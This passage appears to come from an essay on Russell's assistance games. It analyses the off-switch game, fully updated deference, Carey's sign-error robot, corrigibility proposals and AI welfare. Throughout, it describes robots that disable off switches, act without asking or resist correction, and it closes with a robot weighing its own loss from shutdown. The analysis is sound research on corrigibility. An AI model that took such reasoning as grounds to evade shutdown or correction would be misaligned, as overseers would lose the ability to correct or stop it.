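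Robots usually can't complete this kind of reasoning because the calculations are too long. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which one round of reasoning is enough.

In an assistance game, the person supplies the objective, but the robot does much of the predicting, because it has to estimate both what its actions will lead to and what the person thinks of the results. The person and the robot can share the choice of action, as they do when the robot has an off switch.

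### The off switch

A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people turning it off, since it can't achieve much once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove this reason. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

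Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she permits it only if it is good. The robot's options are worth

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Defer to her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because she stops the action in exactly the cases where it would harm her. This advantage depends on her deciding according to what she wants. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the robot off, waiting would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting, so the robot would do better to disable the switch and act.

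Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring to her than by choosing an alternative. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

This result assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the person, and that she knows what she wants and acts on it. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three further conditions: the game is played only once, the human is rational, and human feedback is free. ("CIRL" is an older name for assistance games, and a *corrigible* machine is one that cooperates when people correct it.) Small changes to these conditions can make the robot resist correction, though the post suggests that a robot that nearly always defers may still avoid the worst outcomes.

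### Certainty and mistakes

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Let *p* be the probability that the action is good, and keep the payoffs at +10 and −10. The expected payoff is 20*p* − 10 for acting at once and 10*p* for deferring, so if *p* is at least 0.5, the robot gains 10(1 − *p*) by deferring. This gain is 4 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.99. If interrupting the person reduces the payoff by 0.5, the robot will stop asking once *p* is above 0.95.

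People also make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

which is more than acting is worth only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. So the robot defers only if it thinks that she is less likely to be wrong than it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this kind of calculation to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

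A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school, and say that giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accordingly requires machines to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances, since other behaviour may be desirable elsewhere.

But a robot may be confident and wrong. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that might book its user a hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. It will book without asking if it puts the chance that her answer would be misleading above about 1.2 per cent. People mislead others, and sometimes themselves, about what they want, so a capable assistant would probably allow for this.

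Neth points out that the off switch was meant to protect us if we couldn't write down our preferences correctly. If the robot's deference depends on its initial probabilities, we have to get those right instead, and that may be just as hard.

Even a perfectly rational person may not be the right one to decide, because the robot may know things she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, who include Russell, illustrate this with an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system, and only the assistant can tell which. Only the user knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth

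| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user should agree only if she has the new version, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant that wants only to help her will sometimes run code without asking her.

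One remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. She could then make every decision herself, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues show that allowing only limited communication can make the assistant defer less, and so can giving the user more information.

### A robot with a mistake in it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information about a person's preferences may disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. Yudkowsky argues that a capable machine would do this. Once it had learned all it could from people, it would have no further reason to defer to them, and because it could foresee this, it would protect itself from the start. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

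If the machine ends up with the right idea of what people want, it may not matter much that it no longer defers. The objection is therefore most serious if the machine ends up with the wrong idea and can't be talked out of it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, also identifies this as their point of disagreement.

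Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He added that if they left out the true objective but included one that was 99.9 per cent as good, people would probably still be far better off than they could make themselves. Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't have to be certain. It will stop looking for evidence once it estimates that gathering more isn't worthwhile, and he expects that by then any rule people know how to write would have led it far from what they value.

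Russell's reply would be convincing if designers only had to avoid ruling out the truth, which is much easier than writing down everything people want. But designers can make other mistakes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot whose programmers got a plus or minus sign wrong.

In his game, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is always worth 1. One robot in ten has the sign error, which makes it value the risky action at 54 when the true value is −50. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Letting the robot learn more about her won't help, since it misinterprets whatever it learns. One game in twenty therefore ends in a loss of 50. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than she could gain from all the other games.

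An off switch is no use here if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the programmers make shutdown automatic, the person can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off when it disobeys, which earns her 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small piece of code that people can check thoroughly, and that the machine should have no reason to remove that code.

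*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* responds that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. This is true, but we want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, so it is a serious weakness if the same mistake disables both the machine's judgement and the switch.

Other researchers try to make machines accept correction without relying on the machines' uncertainty. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine separate objectives for deferring to people and for doing its task, and ranks deference above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine with the modified goal accepts updates to it. It points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve a human's preferences, which nobody yet knows how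 to build.

### One agent, two scores

Designers can't be sure what a machine will pursue, so evaluators need to measure more than how well it serves its designers. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the coin. Suppose an agent in a similar game reaches the wall at the end of the level in 95 of 100 levels and the coin in 20. If its designers wanted the coin, it does poorly by their objective, but it is very capable when scored on reaching the wall.

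A second agent keeps falling into pits. It also gets the coin in 20 levels, but reaches the wall in only 22. Someone who looked only at the designers' objective would rate the two agents the same, although they have different faults. The second agent is bad at getting through levels and probably needs more practice. If the first agent gets more practice with the coin always at the end, it may just get better at running past coins in other places. It needs practice on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

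The difference also matters for safety. An agent that fails through incompetence will probably fail at harmful things too, but one that fails because it is pursuing a different goal may pursue that goal very effectively. An evaluator can't distinguish the two kinds of agent from a single low score.

The second score can mislead too. An evaluator who picks the objective after watching an agent can always find one on which it did perfectly, so she should choose the wall before running a new set of levels. Even then, a score of 95 out of 100 doesn't show that reaching the wall is the agent's objective, since it might just move right. She could test this by putting the wall on the left in some levels. She could also retrain the agent briefly with coins in random places. If its coin score rose quickly, it probably already had most of the necessary skills.

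The coin score, which is the one to use under Russell's definition, may be enough for someone deciding whether to buy the agent. But if it were our only measure of intelligence, a machine that was extremely good at getting what it wanted and indifferent to what we wanted would look stupid. That would be a dangerous mistake, and Russell would surely not want us to make it, since he worries about exactly such machines.

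### The objective that remains in the machine

Russell is right that our objectives "are in us, and not in the machines", but a robot in an assistance game still has its own objective, which is to satisfy our preferences. Similarly, a gardener may choose roses entirely according to her employer's taste, but the aim of pleasing her employer is her own. The original definition therefore applies to Russell's machines, which are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objective of satisfying our preferences.

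Russell instead treats the old approach as a special case of the new one. The old approach applies when we can state our objectives completely and correctly. Both descriptions seem right, but his is more useful to someone designing a machine, because it reminds them that they may have stated the objective wrongly.

The designer still has to choose the rule the robot uses to work out what people want, and the robot isn't uncertain about that rule. According to Yudkowsky, once the robot is running, it wouldn't let anyone change the rule. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that the robot assumes each person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. If people's preferences are too inconsistent for one utility function to describe, more observation won't correct that assumption.

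Even "our objectives" leaves open whose objectives count. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve a person as she is then or as she will be in 2035. He also worries that a machine might gradually shift her preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If the grower's robot persuaded him to stop caring about his crop, it could satisfy him without heating the greenhouse. If his neighbour dislikes the noise of the heater, somebody has to decide how much weight to give the neighbour's objection. In practice the designer will make many of these decisions, perhaps without noticing.

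### What entitlement could depend on

If human objectives also derive from whatever shaped us, as Dennett argues, the fact that we made machines to serve our objectives can't explain why we are entitled to our own and they are not. Nor do we think people lose that entitlement because someone created them for a purpose. A couple may have a daughter because they want someone to take over the farm, but that doesn't give them a right to decide her career.

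According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for reproduction, not for truth, so we have less reason to trust them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine how such arguments affect the main technical approaches to aligning AI with human values, and favour a "parliamentary" approach. If these arguments succeed, we can't assume that an objective is worth serving just because humans have it, but that doesn't show that a machine's objectives would be any better.

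Risk is a more promising ground for restricting machines. We can't yet check reliably what a capable machine is pursuing, and it could do a great deal of harm. We sometimes quarantine a traveller who may carry a dangerous disease, though he has done nothing wrong and has interests like anyone else's. We can restrict machines for a similar reason without denying that they have interests. But the justification weakens as we get better at checking, and we may owe them something in the meantime, as we owe the traveller food and a decent room.

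The remaining ground is Russell's descriptive claim. If nothing can be good or bad for a machine, it has nothing to be entitled to.

### Whether machines have interests

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or *robustly agentic*, which roughly means able to pursue goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. They think either might be enough for a system to have interests that matter morally. They don't claim that any current system has such interests, but they say AI companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies.

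Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). They argue that several leading theories of mind and wellbeing together imply that some existing systems can be better or worse off, perhaps even without being conscious. On one such theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. If Isabella Rodriguez, the inhabitant of the simulated town, really wants people to come to her Valentine's party, she is better off if they do.

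But this depends on whether Isabella wants anything. The same language model controls every inhabitant of the town, so it isn't clear whether the interests would belong to her, to the model or to neither. It is also unclear whether anybody would have lost anything if someone stopped the simulation, saved it and restarted it a year later.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may well depend on being alive, and that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present path. This resembles Bruiger and Jaeger's view that nothing matters to a machine that doesn't have to keep itself in existence. But Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could also reply to his argument, since they doubt that wellbeing requires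 consciousness.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has pointed out that what language models say is poor evidence of whether they feel anything. They learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so they can produce the same descriptions whether or not they have any. When an animal nurses an injured leg, we have no such reason to suspect that it is copying us. Better evidence might come from a model's behaviour in situations its training text doesn't cover, or from what happens inside it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences often fail to motivate them. This counts somewhat against models having interests, though a person can also have an interest in something that doesn't motivate her, such as seeing a dentist.

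So Russell's claim is very plausible for a heater and less certain for an agent that keeps memories and forms new aims over a long period. Some companies already act on this uncertainty. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status.

Even if a machine had interests, it might be right to defer. Suppose that the robot in the off-switch game loses 5 if it is shut down, and that it values its own losses and the person's equally. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which is more than the 2 it expects from acting at once. Disabling the switch would be better only if the robot lost more than 10 from being shut down. But in an assistance game the only payoff is the human's, so a designer who thought the machine had something to lose would have to add its loss to the game and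 decide how much it should count.
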